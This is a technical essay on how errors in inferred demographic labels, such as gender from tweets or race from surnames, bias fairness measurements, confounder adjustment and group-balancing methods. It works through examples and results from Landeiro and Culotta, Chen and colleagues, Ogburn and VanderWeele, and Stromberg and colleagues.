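In their 2017 paper, Landeiro and Culotta state without qualification that the recorded correlation underestimates the true one, or |r(y,z′)| < |r(y,z)|. In this example the inequality fails for every true correlation from −0.125 to 0.5. Their supporting experiment could not have exposed this exception because they flipped gender labels at random, which makes the errors nondifferential. Dividing the recorded 0.2 by 0.6 to undo the supposed shrinkage gives 0.33, which is further from the true value of zero than the uncorrected figure.

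### Guessing the attribute from the same text

Differential error is likely when a program predicts the attribute from the same features that predict the target. Landeiro and Culotta, for example, guess a user's gender from the same tweets they use to predict whether the user lives in New York or Los Angeles. The error is nondifferential only if the guess is unrelated to the city among users of the same true gender. But the tweets of New York women differ from those of Los Angeles women, or the main classifier would have nothing to learn beyond gender. The guess is therefore unrelated to the city only if the gender classifier ignores the words that differ between the cities or their effects on the guess cancel out.

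The gender classifier may well use words that indicate the city. Suppose that most of the women in its training data live in New York and most of the men in Los Angeles. The classifier will learn that "brooklyn" suggests a woman and "dodgers" a man, so its gender predictions will be confounded by city. On the main dataset, it will then label too many New York men as women and too many Los Angeles women as men, which is the pattern in the worked example with New York as y = 1. Landeiro and Culotta report no error rates by city, so the size and direction of any such effect in their data are unknown.

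Errors in the protected attribute can also depend on errors in the target when both labels are predicted. A classifier supplied the smoking labels for about 5,500 of the 10,000 tweets used for Landeiro and Culotta's second dataset, and their method predicts gender from the same users' tweets. An unusual turn of phrase could therefore cause errors in both labels. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*, a review of epidemiological methods, lists such dependent errors among the exceptions to the rule that nondifferential error weakens an association. Its example is a questionnaire in which people report both their exposure and their illness.

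### Unequal errors in guesses from names

Guessing gender from a first name avoids this problem, because the name is usually not among the features. But names also carry information about ethnicity, age and social class, and the tools that guess gender from them fail much more often for some people than for others.

Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, compared the predictions of several tools with how 19,924 authors of social science articles described themselves in a survey. The most popular gender tool, genderize.io, was wrong for only 4.6% of them, but it mislabeled women 3.5 times as often as men. It gave the wrong gender for 43% of Chinese women, 13% of Chinese men, and every non-binary author, since it has no non-binary category.

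Differences in error rates between groups can make labelling errors depend on the target, which is called differential error. This happens when a group with a high error rate is more common at one value of the target than at another. Suppose that a tool mislabels 43% of Chinese women and 5% of other women, and that Chinese women make up 30% of the women with y = 1 but only 5% of those with y = 0. The tool will then mislabel about 16% of the women with y = 1 and 7% of those with y = 0, even if the error rate within each group is the same for both values of y.

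Social class can have the same effect. Lockhart and colleagues found that the race tools were more likely to recognise Black scholars as Black if a parent had a PhD than if their parents had not attended college, while the pattern was the opposite among Indian scholars. Loan decisions and health outcomes often vary with family background, so if either is the target, these errors will depend on it, in directions that differ between groups.

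Guesses of race can be far less accurate than guesses of gender. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested seven traditional tools and three large language models. The race tests used North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. A tool that used only surnames labeled 82% of Black voters as white. Adding each voter's home census tract raised the share of Black voters it labeled correctly from 17% to 63%.

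The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest accuracy of any tool, 89% among the voters it labeled. But it labeled only half of the voters, leaving out 75% of Black voters and 18% of Hispanic voters. Missing labels can also bias an association. Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" had a mean age of 55.0, against 50.1 for all Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were younger than Black voters overall. The age gap between white and Black voters was 10.3 years using Haiku's labels, but the true gap was 4.3. Pipal and colleagues attribute 4.4 of the 6.0 excess years to which voters were labeled and the rest to wrong labels.

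Researchers can also create this kind of gap by discarding uncertain guesses. *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, a comparison of three tools, finds that requiring a minimum confidence level disproportionately excludes people from Asian countries.

### Overstated disparities from surname and address

US lenders generally may not ask applicants for credit cards or car loans about their race, so regulators looking for discrimination have had to guess it. They usually use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which works like BIFSG but uses only surname and address. Regulators used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, which was controversial partly because studies had found that BISG overstates disparities. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) tried to explain this overstatement. They studied the common practice of thresholding,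 in which analysts assign a person to a race if the predicted probability exceeds a cut-off such as 0.8 and otherwise drop the person from the analysis.

In their simplest example, two neighbourhoods have 100 loan applicants each. The rich one contains 70 members of an advantaged group and 30 members of a disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. The lender approves everybody in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 percentage points. A procedure that guesses race from location alone, with a cut-off of 0.5, labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood as advantaged and everyone in the poor one as disadvantaged, so the estimated gap is 100 points. The errors depend entirely on the target, because the procedure mislabels every approved applicant from the disadvantaged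 group and none of that group's rejected applicants.

In the second example, a lender favours the disadvantaged group at each income level. In the rich neighbourhood it approves 80% of the disadvantaged group and 70% of the advantaged group, and in the poor one it approves 30% and 20%. The advantaged group still has the higher overall rate, 55% against 45%, because more of its members live in the rich neighbourhood. Thresholding widens this gap from 10 points to 46.

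Chen and colleagues prove that thresholding overstates the gap if the following comparisons all hold and at least one of them is strict:

- **Between neighbours:** in the areas where either group predominates enough to pass the cut-off, disadvantaged applicants have approval rates at least as high as those of advantaged applicants.
- **Between areas:** advantaged applicants do at least as well where their own group predominates as elsewhere, and disadvantaged applicants do no better where theirs predominates than elsewhere.

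If all the comparisons are reversed, thresholding understates the gap. If they differ in direction, the result depends on their sizes and on the cut-off. The theorem applies to any set of clues to race, including surnames, but is most intuitive when the clue is location.

Real lending data contained two opposing biases. Chen and colleagues used about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which federal records include the applicant's race. The public files omit surnames, so the researchers predicted race from the racial make-up of the applicant's census tract alone. Most people lived in tracts where white applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, which on its own would make thresholding understate the gap. But Black and Hispanic applicants had lower approval rates where their own group predominated than elsewhere. This second effect was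 larger, so thresholding overstated the disparity for both groups.

The overstatement grew with the cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%, and those who still had one came from the most segregated areas. Since BISG also relies on location, Chen and colleagues conclude that the same mechanism largely explains its overstatements, though they did not test BISG itself.

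They also examined an estimator that counts each person towards every group in proportion to the predicted probabilities, instead of assigning labels. Its bias depends only on differences between neighbours. It would recover the 40-point gap in the first example exactly and estimate the 10-point gap in the second at about 18 points. In the mortgage data it understated the disparities.

In the car-insurance data of Xin and colleagues, mixing alone reduced the monthly premium gap between Black and white voters from $2.66 to $1.71, but with the voters' own premiums, the same predicted labels gave a gap of $3.42, 29% more than the true one. Both the program's errors and the premiums followed the racial make-up of ZIP codes. After adjustment for age, gender and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the predicted labels still overstated the gap, giving $2.27 instead of $1.74. This dataset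 is close to a worst case, because the premiums vary only with ZIP code, age and gender.

In Pipal and colleagues' sample, 73% of Black voters and 20% of white voters were registered Democrats, and the labels from every tool understated this gap, by 36% to 65%. This is probably because Black and white voters differ sharply in party even when they live close together, so mislabeled voters pull each recorded group's average towards the other's. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the target as well as the tool, and a result for loans may not hold for party registration.

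*ℓBISG* (2026) shows that assigning each person to their most probable race still shrinks the estimated disparity within an area if people of the same race there have the same distribution of outcomes whatever their names. Pooling the areas can still overstate the disparity, as the neighbourhood examples show.

### More than two categories

When an attribute has three or more categories, even nondifferential errors can widen the gap between two groups or create one. Suppose groups A, B and C have 1,000 members each, and that 10%, 20% and 60% of them, respectively, have y = 1. The data list 30% of group C as members of B, at the same rate for both values of the target, and contain no other errors. Recorded group B then has 1,300 members, of whom 200 + 180 = 380, or 29%, have y = 1. The gap between A and B grows from 10 points to 19. If the true rate in B had been 10%, the same as in A, the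 recorded gap would have been about 12 points.

The gap between B and C shrinks from 40 points to 31. *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* states the general pattern for an exposure with three levels. If errors occur only between levels 2 and 3, the odds ratio comparing those two levels moves towards the null unless the errors are extreme, but their odds ratios relative to level 1 can move in either direction. Most analysts use the largest group as the baseline, so they make the comparisons for which the direction of bias is not guaranteed.

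Merging categories does not restore the guarantee, because an error that is nondifferential across three groups can become differential across two. If the analyst reduces the attribute to B and not-B, everybody wrongly recorded as B comes from C, where y = 1 is common. The data therefore list 26% of the non-members with y = 1 as members of B, but only 9% of those with y = 0.

### Detecting differential error

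Researchers can detect the problem with a sample that contains both the true attribute and the target. They draw people at random from the training data, obtain their true attribute, for example by asking them, and calculate the error rates separately for each value of the target. In the worked example, the error rate across the whole sample would be 20% for both genders. Calculated separately for the two target values, it would be 10% and 30% for women, and 30% and 10% for men.

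The researcher has to compare error rates among people with the same true attribute. The share of recorded women who are women is unsuitable for this comparison because it varies with the target whenever gender and target are associated. In the balanced smoking example, where the errors are nondifferential, 97% of smokers recorded as women are women, compared with 31% of non-smokers recorded as women. People without a recorded value need their own row in the table, because missing labels can also depend on the target. When the target is a number such as age, the researcher can compare its average among correctly labelled, mislabelled and unlabelled people who share the same true attribute.

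Small samples can reveal only large differences in error rates. With 100 people in each combination of gender and target, a difference between 10% and 30% is more than three and a half times its standard error. With 25 in each, it is less than twice its standard error and could be due to chance. Error rates of 17.5% and 22.5%, reversed between the genders, would add 0.05 to the correlation, and detecting that difference reliably within one gender would take about 1,000 people per combination. A check that finds no difference therefore limits how large the problem could be but doesn't rule it out. Among voters of the same race in the same county, Pipal and colleagues found no detectable link between how strongly a surname suggested a Black voter and the voter's party or age, but they call the test limited.

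Landeiro and Culotta's procedure cannot check whether labelling errors depend on the target. It estimates the gender classifier's errors on a separate dataset that records gender but not the target, so it yields only overall error rates. Adding the target to that dataset would help only if the classifier made the same errors there as on the main training data. Labelling gender in a random part of the main data avoids that assumption and also supplies the error rates for each target value that corrections for differential error require.

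## Why adjusting for a misclassified attribute leaves the classifier confounded

Even when labelling errors are unrelated to the target, they undo much of the adjustment. In the smoking example, where 90% of the women and 50% of the men in the training data smoke, adjusting for true gender reduces the weight of the word "bestie" to zero. Now suppose the records list the wrong gender for 20% of each group, regardless of whether they smoke or use the word.

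| | People out of 1,000 | Share who are women | Smoking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as women, use "bestie" | 325 | 92% | 87% |
| Recorded as women, don't use it | 175 | 57% | 73% |
| Recorded as men, use "bestie" | 175 | 43% | 67% |
| Recorded as men, don't use it | 325 | 8% | 53% |

Among people recorded as women, and equally among those recorded as men, the smoking rate is 14 percentage points higher for those who use the word than for those who don't. This gap exists because each recorded group still contains both genders, and use of the word is correlated with actual gender within each group. Back-door adjustment averages over the two recorded genders, so it predicts a smoking rate of 77% for people who use the word and 63% for people who don't. The gap would be 20 points without any adjustment and zero with correct labels. Adjusting for the faulty record therefore removes only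 30% of the bias and leaves the rest as residual confounding.

### Two mechanisms

Landeiro and Culotta (2017) give two related reasons for this failure. The first is attenuation bias, which shrinks the recorded attribute's weight, so the attribute takes less weight away from the words that track gender (the undertraining effect). In the example, a linear model gives gender a weight of 40 points with correct labels but only 20 points with the faulty ones.

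The other reason is that mislabelling makes it harder to detect which words track the attribute. Women make up 75% of the people who use "bestie", but only 65% in the records. Among people who don't use it, women make up 25%, but 35% in the records. The correlation between the word and gender therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.3 in the data, which gives the model weaker evidence that the word indicates gender.

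Landeiro and Culotta strengthen the adjustment by increasing the value v of the gender feature, but this does not solve the problem. A larger v reduces the penalty on the feature's weight, but the bias in the example arises in a model with no penalty.

### The size of the remaining bias

Landeiro and Culotta support their explanation with an experiment and give no formula for the bias that remains. A linear model supplies one. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, set up such a model for studies of nutrition, where a confounder such as salt intake is often badly measured. Scale every variable to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that the feature x has no effect of its own:

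y = gz + error

x = cz + error

z′ = √k z + error

The three errors are unrelated to one another and to z. The effect of the attribute on the target is g, the correlation between the attribute and the feature is c, and the reliability of the record, k, is the squared correlation between z and z′. For a binary attribute with nondifferential errors, k equals (Se + Sp − 1)(PPV + NPV − 1), where the covariance shrinks by the first factor and the rate difference by the second.

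The correlations follow directly. The feature and the target have a correlation of gc, the target and the record g√k, and the feature and the record c√k. In a regression of y on x and z′, the weight on x is

[r(x,y) − r(y,z′) × r(x,z′)] / [1 − r(x,z′)²]

and substituting the three correlations gives

remaining bias = gc(1 − k) / (1 − kc²)

If the feature does have an effect of its own, the regression estimates that effect plus this bias.

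In the numerator, the regression starts from the confounded association gc and subtracts the product of two correlations, one between target and record and the other between feature and record. Attenuation multiplies the first correlation by √k, and the blurring of gendered words multiplies the second by √k, so the regression subtracts gck when it should subtract gc.

In the smoking example, c is 0.5 and k is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Adjustment reduces the bias from 0.50g to 0.5 × 0.64/0.91 × g, or about 0.35g. The next table gives the share of the bias that remains after adjustment when a given percentage of the labels in a balanced dataset are wrong.

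| Wrong labels | Reliability k | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 | 20% | 24% | 39% |
| 10% | 0.64 | 37% | 43% | 61% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 65% | 70% | 83% |
| 30% | 0.16 | 85% | 88% | 94% |

Small error rates leave a disproportionate share of the bias in place. With 10% of the labels wrong, a word with c = 0.5 keeps 43% of its bias. The words that track gender most closely keep the largest share, and these are the words the adjustment most needs to suppress. If a word reveals gender almost as well as the record does, the model gains little accuracy by relying on the record instead.

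The problem is even worse for small groups. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, a record with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 has a reliability of only about 0.25. Adjusting for it leaves about 80% of the bias of a word with c = 0.5. This is more than in the balanced example, even though this record is correct for more people.

A text classifier uses thousands of words at once, and together they reveal more about gender than any one of them does. The formula extends to this case through omitted-variable bias. A model that contains the words and the record still omits true gender, so the bias in each word's weight is g times the weight that word would have in a linear prediction of z from all the words and z′. Let R² be the share of the variation in z that a linear prediction from the words alone can explain. Adding the record to that prediction multiplies every word's weight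 by the same factor:

(1 − k) / (1 − kR²)

On the Twitter data, Landeiro and Culotta's gender classifier was wrong for about 20% of users. In a balanced dataset, this error rate corresponds to a squared correlation of 0.36 between gender and the classifier's guess, which suggests that R² is roughly 0.36. If 20% of the recorded labels are also wrong, independently of the words, about 74% of the bias remains.

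More data makes this bias easier to mistake for a real finding. In the smoking example with 100 people, the spurious gap of 14 points would be about one and a half times its standard error, and an analyst would probably dismiss it. With 1,000 people, the gap would be almost five times its standard error. Zoh and colleagues make the same point about large nutrition studies, which have more statistical power to detect false associations as well as true ones.

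### Experiments with injected errors

Landeiro and Culotta used the Twitter data for city and gender to test the effect of labelling errors. They took the recorded genders as correct, flipped each one with a fixed probability, and ran back-door adjustment with the altered labels. Gender and city were strongly correlated in the training data and only weakly in the test data.

Without adjustment, the classifier's F1 score was 0.79. Adjustment with the original labels raised it to 0.85, but the score fell quickly as the label error rate increased. Landeiro and Culotta also report that the standard deviation of F1 across different shifts rose from 0.028 with no flipped labels to 0.062 with 20% flipped, which means the classifier performed less consistently from one shift to another.

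To show how much of the adjustment's benefit that represents, the table uses a standard deviation of 0.071 as the value for an adjustment that has stopped working, and compares the results with the linear model for R² = 0.36. The 0.071 comes from a separate experiment in which they predicted gender from users' tweets and deliberately degraded the predictions. It is the value when the predictions were barely better than chance, so that adjusting for them should achieve almost nothing.

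| Labels flipped | Standard deviation of F1 | Share of the rise from 0.028 to 0.071 | Share of bias remaining in the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.028 | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.037 | 21% | 27% |
| 10% | 0.052 | 56% | 47% |
| 15% | 0.056 | 65% | 62% |
| 20% | 0.062 | 79% | 74% |

The two columns agree more closely than one should expect, since F1 does not change in proportion to the weights and the two experiments may not have covered exactly the same shifts. But in both, half of the protection appears to be lost at an error rate of around 10%.

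In their 2018 paper, Landeiro and Culotta repeated the experiment with error rates of up to 45%. F1 was 0.78 without adjustment and 0.82 with adjustment using the original labels, a gain of four points compared with six in the earlier experiment. The score again fell as the errors increased, and the method lost much of its robustness. At a 45% error rate, the reliability of a balanced record is only 0.01, so the record gives the adjustment almost no information about the true attribute.

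A truly correct record might gain more than these four to six points, because the original labels were themselves guesses from first names.

### Why ordinary test data hide the loss

On test data that resemble the training data, residual confounding does no harm and can even look like an advantage.

In the smoking example, three classifiers predict smoking only from whether a person uses the word "bestie". One makes no adjustment, one adjusts for the faulty gender record, and one adjusts for true gender. The table shows how far each classifier's predicted smoking rates are from the actual rates in two populations, both with an overall smoking rate of 70%. The first population resembles the training data. In the second, the association between gender and smoking is reversed, so 50% of the women and 90% of the men smoke.

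| | Predicted rates with and without the word | Error, same association | Error, reversed association |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 80% and 60% | 0 points | 20 points |
| Adjustment with 20% wrong labels | 77% and 63% | 3 points | 17 points |
| Adjustment with correct labels | 70% and 70% | 10 points | 10 points |

When the association between the protected attribute and the class label is the same in training and testing, misclassified attribute labels appear to give a better adjustment than correct ones. A researcher who chose between two sources of gender labels by the final classifier's accuracy on such data could therefore pick the less accurate source. Landeiro and Culotta found that a working adjustment lowered the score on such data when they predicted smoking from real tweets. Back-door adjustment with the observed gender labels scored about 5 points below the best method.

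Researchers need test data in which the target's association with the true attribute differs from that in the training data to see the loss from labelling errors. Resampling by the recorded attribute changes this association less than intended. If 20% of the gender labels in a balanced dataset are wrong, a test set with a recorded correlation of −0.8 between target and gender has a true correlation of only −0.48.

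### Noisy adjustment compared with no adjustment

Adjusting for a faulty record removed some of the bias in all these examples. Epidemiologists have studied whether it always does when estimating the effect of a treatment on an outcome. Greenland (1980), in *The effect of misclassification in the presence of covariates*, concluded that misclassifying a confounder causes a partial loss of the ability to control for it. He argued that adjusting for a binary confounder with nondifferential errors gives an estimate between the unadjusted one and the true one, which would mean that noisy adjustment is never worse than none.

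Epidemiologists cited this result for three decades before Ogburn and VanderWeele (2011) proved it in *On the Nondifferential Misclassification of a Binary Confounder*. Their proof requires an extra condition called monotonicity, which means that the confounder must change the outcome in the same direction among treated and untreated people. Suppose the treatment is using a particular word, the outcome is smoking and the confounder is gender. Then women must smoke at least as much as men both among people who use the word and among those who don't, or no more than men in both groups.

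The counterexample has 1,194 people. Among the treated, the outcome occurs in 11.5% of group members and 2.3% of non-members. Among the untreated, the figures are 0.5% and 9.1%, so membership raises the risk for treated people and lowers it for untreated people. Every member is recorded correctly, but a quarter of the non-members are recorded as members.

| | Risk if treated | Risk if untreated | Risk ratio |
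|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 8.0% | 6.4% | 1.244 |
| Adjustment for the faulty record | 7.0% | 5.8% | 1.203 |
| Adjustment for true membership | 6.5% | 5.2% | 1.246 |

The unadjusted ratio is almost exactly right, but only by luck. Confounding inflates both risks by about 23%, and the two errors cancel in the ratio. Adjusting for the faulty record makes both risks more accurate but leaves the first 8% too high and the second 12% too high, so the errors no longer cancel and the ratio gets worse. This cannot happen under monotonicity, because confounding then pushes the two risks in opposite directions and correcting either error moves the comparison towards the truth.

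More accurate records can also do more harm when monotonicity fails. In the same example, as the share of members whom the record identifies falls from 100% to 68%, the adjusted odds ratio steadily improves until it equals the true one. Ogburn and VanderWeele prove that this cannot happen under monotonicity as long as sensitivity and specificity are both at least 0.5. They also prove that, for the average effect among treated people, adjusting for the misclassified attribute always gives an estimate between the unadjusted and true ones, even without monotonicity.

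Monotonicity concerns the true confounder, which the researcher does not observe. Peña (2020), in *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder*, proved that a check on the recorded confounder can either confirm or refute the condition. Ogburn and VanderWeele had believed that it could only refute it. If the outcome changes in the same direction with the recorded attribute among treated and untreated people, it also does so with the true attribute. A researcher who trusts that the errors are nondifferential can therefore check the condition in the data, subject to sampling error.

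Peña also drew 10,000 sets of probabilities at random to see how often noisy adjustment helps. The adjusted estimate lay between the unadjusted estimate and the true value in 94% of the sets, including all of those that satisfied monotonicity (about half) and 87% of the rest. But it was usually closer to the unadjusted estimate. Peña cautions that real problems are not random draws, so 94% is not the chance that a particular adjustment will help.

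Other conditions can replace monotonicity. Peña (2021), in *On the Non-Monotonicity of a Non-Differentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder*, shows that noisy adjustment lands in between if three things hold:

- Half of the population belongs to the group.
- The record is equally accurate for members and non-members, and no worse than chance.
- The treatment is as common among members as its absence is among non-members, at 50% or more.

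"Bestie" meets these conditions, since 75% of women use it and 75% of men don't. Most words don't meet them all. For example, if 6% of women and 2% of men use a word, the last condition fails, and the researcher must rely on monotonicity. For continuous variables in a linear model, Peña proves that the noisy estimate lies between the unadjusted estimate and the one adjusted for the true attribute.

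The argument above does not cover an attribute with several unordered categories, such as ethnicity. Ogburn and VanderWeele cite work by Brenner showing that adjusting for a misclassified confounder with more than two categories can produce more bias than not adjusting, or bias in the opposite direction, even when the errors are nondifferential.

Westfall and Yarkoni reported in 2016 that when researchers control for a noisy confounder, the false positive rate is near its nominal 5% if reliability is close to 0 or 1 and highest in between. If this result depended on the confounder's reliability alone, moderately accurate records would generally be the most harmful kind, and could be worse than useless ones.

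Zoh and colleagues traced the result to an assumption that the exposure and the confounder are equally reliable. If both reliabilities are near zero, the measured exposure is almost pure noise and can have almost no association, real or spurious, with anything. In the linear model with c = 0.5, the spurious weight rises from 0.14g at a shared reliability of 0.1 to 0.20g at 0.36, then falls to 0.11g at 0.8. When the exposure is measured without error, measuring the confounder more accurately always reduces the spurious association.

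Text classifiers usually fit this second case, because a program can count the words in a text exactly. Speech that software has transcribed with errors would be an exception. If better recordings made both the transcripts and the gender labels more accurate, the spurious weights could at first increase.

### Classifiers with thousands of features

The epidemiological results concern the average effect of one binary treatment. *Quantitative Bias Analysis for a Misclassified Confounder* sets out typical assumptions for such work, including that the treatment and outcome are measured without error and that treated and untreated people with the same confounder value are comparable. Although a word's weight in a classifier is not a causal effect, the ordering of the three estimates follows from arithmetic on group averages, so it also holds for associations. The results therefore apply directly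 to a model with a single binary feature.

With many features, the linear model gives a stronger guarantee. Adjusting for recorded gender multiplies the bias of every word by the same factor between 0 and 1, so no word becomes more confounded. This assumes nondifferential errors, additive effects with no interaction between a word and gender, a model without a penalty, and plenty of data. Landeiro and Culotta use penalised logistic regression, and Zoh and colleagues warn that their linear results do not readily extend to models with non-linear link functions, which include logistic regression. The noise experiments suggest a similar pattern in practice, but they cover only one dataset and one kind of error.

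The assumption about errors is most doubtful when a program predicts gender from the same words that the main classifier uses. The prediction then adds no information about gender beyond what those words contain, so a flexible model with unlimited data would gain nothing from it.

Landeiro and Culotta found that back-door adjustment performed much like plain logistic regression when they used their best predicted gender labels, which were wrong for about 20% of users. The standard deviation of F1 was 0.064, compared with 0.062 when they flipped 20% of the labels at random and 0.071 when the predictions were close to chance. The small remaining benefit may come from the separate dataset on which they trained the gender classifier. Its predictions add information about which words women and men use, which the main training set may be too small to provide.

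## Misclassified groups in downsampling and reweighting

Instead of adjusting for the attribute, a researcher can balance the training data so that all four combinations of target and attribute count equally. This works with any classifier, including the fine-tuned networks for which back-door adjustment has done poorly. But it depends just as heavily on the recorded attribute, which the researcher uses to assign each example to a combination.

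Downsampling discards examples at random until every combination is as common as the rarest one. Upweighting keeps all the examples and weights each one's training loss in inverse proportion to the size of its combination. With four combinations, examples from a combination that makes up 2% of the data get a weight of 1/(4 × 0.02) = 12.5, and those from one that makes up 48% get about 0.5.

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues prove in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024) that downsampling and reweighting are equivalent when data are unlimited. The average training loss is the sum of each combination's average loss multiplied by its share of the data. Reweighting divides out the shares, leaving the plain average of the four losses, which downsampling also gives. In a finite sample, downsampling is more erratic because it discards data and the result depends on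 which examples remain.

A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer is a linear classifier that uses those numbers. Researchers often train the network normally, then keep the representation and refit only the last layer on balanced data. This method, called last-layer retraining, takes little compute and needs relatively few examples.

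The usual measure of success is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations the classifier handles worst. If 96% of women and 4% of men smoke, a classifier that predicts smoking purely from gender is right for 96% of people, but its worst-group accuracy is zero because it is wrong about every man who smokes. If the proportions of the four combinations are all that changes between training and use, overall accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy.

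### How wrong labels undo the balancing

A sample of 10,000 people from that population includes 4,800 women who smoke, 4,800 men who don't, 200 men who smoke and 200 women who don't. The correlation between gender and smoking is 0.92. Downsampling with correct labels keeps 200 people from each of these four groups, which makes gender and smoking unrelated.

Now suppose the records list the wrong gender for 10% of people, whether or not they smoke. The 660 people recorded as men who smoke are 180 men and 480 women, and the 4,340 recorded as women who smoke are 4,320 women and 20 men. Downsampling reduces every recorded combination of gender and smoking to 660 people, so about three men remain among the recorded female smokers. In total, about 183 of the 2,640 people in the sample are men who smoke, which is 7% instead of 25%. The same holds for women who don't smoke. As a result, 86% of the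 women and 14% of the men in the sample smoke, and the correlation between gender and smoking is 0.72.

Let π be the true share of each rare combination and p the share of wrong attribute labels. The share that appears in the records is

π′ = (1 − p)π + p(½ − π)

When both target and attribute are evenly split, the correlation between them is 1 − 4π. The recorded correlation is therefore

1 − 4π′ = (1 − 2p)(1 − 4π)

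When both error rates equal p, the attenuation factor Se + Sp − 1 is 1 − 2p. Here it reduces the correlation from 0.92 to 0.74. Upweighting therefore gives people recorded as belonging to the rare combinations a weight of 3.8 instead of 12.5, and most of them actually belong to the common combinations.

Stromberg and colleagues also derive the true share of each rare combination after downsampling:

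(1 − p)π/(4π′) + pπ/(4(½ − π′))

Writing r for the original correlation and k for the reliability of the record, which is (1 − 2p)² here, one can simplify this to

remaining correlation = r(1 − k)/(1 − kr²)

The fraction has the same form as the fraction of bias that remains after adjusting for a faulty record in a linear model, except that r replaces the correlation between the attribute and a word. Balancing on a faulty record therefore fails in much the same way as adjusting for it, and both leave the largest share of the problem where the association is strongest.

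### The decline to ordinary training

To find the effect on accuracy, Stromberg and colleagues model the representations of the four combinations as four clouds of points. Each cloud has a symmetric distribution, such as a Gaussian, and all four have the same covariance. The model rests on these assumptions:

- The two rare combinations are equally common, and so are the two values of the target.
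- Changing the target shifts the centre of the cloud by the same amount for both values of the attribute.
- The shift due to the target and the shift due to the attribute are at right angles, after rescaling for the spread of the clouds.
- Attribute labels flip with probability p, independently of everything else.

When a linear last layer is fitted by least squares to unlimited data, downsampling and upweighting provably have the same worst-group accuracy, which falls steadily as the labelling error rate p rises from 0 to ½. At p = ½ it equals that of ordinary training, because all four recorded groups are equally common and there is no imbalance to correct. If the data were balanced from the start, labelling errors make no difference at any p.

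The proof treats noisy downsampling as ordinary training on data with the remaining correlation. For Gaussian clouds, its formula for worst-group accuracy is

Φ[(D² − wA²) / (2√(D² + w²A²))]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and D and A are the distances that the target and the attribute shift the centres, in standard deviations. The quantity w measures how far the classifier relies on the attribute. It equals r/(1 + (1 − r²)A²/4), with r now the remaining correlation, so it is zero when the data are truly balanced. The table applies the formula to the smoking data, assuming that D and A are both 3.

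| Wrong labels | Recorded share of each rare combination | True share after balancing | Remaining correlation | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 25.0% | 0 | 93% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 20.1% | 0.19 | 92% |
| 5% | 4.3% | 11.1% | 0.56 | 87% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 6.9% | 0.72 | 82% |
| 20% | 11.2% | 3.8% | 0.85 | 74% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 2.0% | 0.92 | 65% |

Misclassifying the attribute reduces accuracy less than it reduces balance. An error rate of 5% restores more than half of the original correlation but removes only about a fifth of the gain in worst-group accuracy. A classifier with strong evidence about the target may not rely heavily on the attribute until the confounding is stronger.

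### Regularized Annotation of Domains

Ordinary training ignores attribute labels, so errors in them cannot affect it. Stromberg and colleagues wanted a method that was equally immune but had better worst-group accuracy. Their proposal, Regularized Annotation of Domains (RAD), guesses which examples belong to the rare combinations from a classifier's mistakes:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the target from the unbalanced data, with a strong L1 penalty. This penalty charges for the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to zero.
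2. Mark every training example that this classifier gets wrong as a likely member of a rare combination.
3. Refit the last layer on all the examples, giving the marked ones a larger weight.

The strong penalty leaves the first classifier with few features, and in confounded data these tend to be the ones correlated with the attribute. In the smoking data, the classifier would mostly predict smoking from gender. It would then misclassify the men who smoke and the women who don't, the people the second step is meant to find.

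When Stromberg and colleagues used an L2 penalty in the first step instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 84% to 68% on a dataset of celebrity photographs and from 82% to 51% on a dataset of online comments. It barely changed on two partly artificial image datasets.

### Results by dataset and noise level

They tested RAD on five public datasets, flipping up to 20% of the attribute labels at random:

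- **CMNIST:** handwritten digits, with low or high digit as the target and colour as the attribute.
- **CelebA:** photographs of celebrities, with blond hair as the target and gender as the attribute.
- **Waterbirds:** birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with the type of bird as the target and the background as the attribute.
- **MultiNLI:** pairs of sentences, with their logical relation as the target and the presence of a negation word as the attribute.
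- **CivilComments:** online comments, with toxicity as the target and any mention of a minority group as the attribute.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Neither ordinary retraining nor RAD uses the attribute labels for training, so noise does not change their scores.

| Dataset | Ordinary retraining | Upweighting, 0% noise | 5% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
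| CMNIST | 91.8 | 95.2 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 93.1 | 94.1 |
| CelebA | 44.3 | 86.1 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 78.7 | 83.5 |
| Waterbirds | 87.4 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 92.5 |
| MultiNLI | 65.5 | 74.3 | 69.2 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 68.5 |
| CivilComments | 58.6 | 81.1 | 81.0 | 80.9 | 80.7 | 81.6 |

On MultiNLI, upweighting lost almost all its advantage over ordinary retraining at 10% noise. On CelebA, it lost seven points at 20% noise but remained far better than ordinary retraining. The CelebA retraining data contained about 91 blond men and more than 1,400 blond women. With 10% of the labels flipped, about 36% of the people recorded as blond men actually were.

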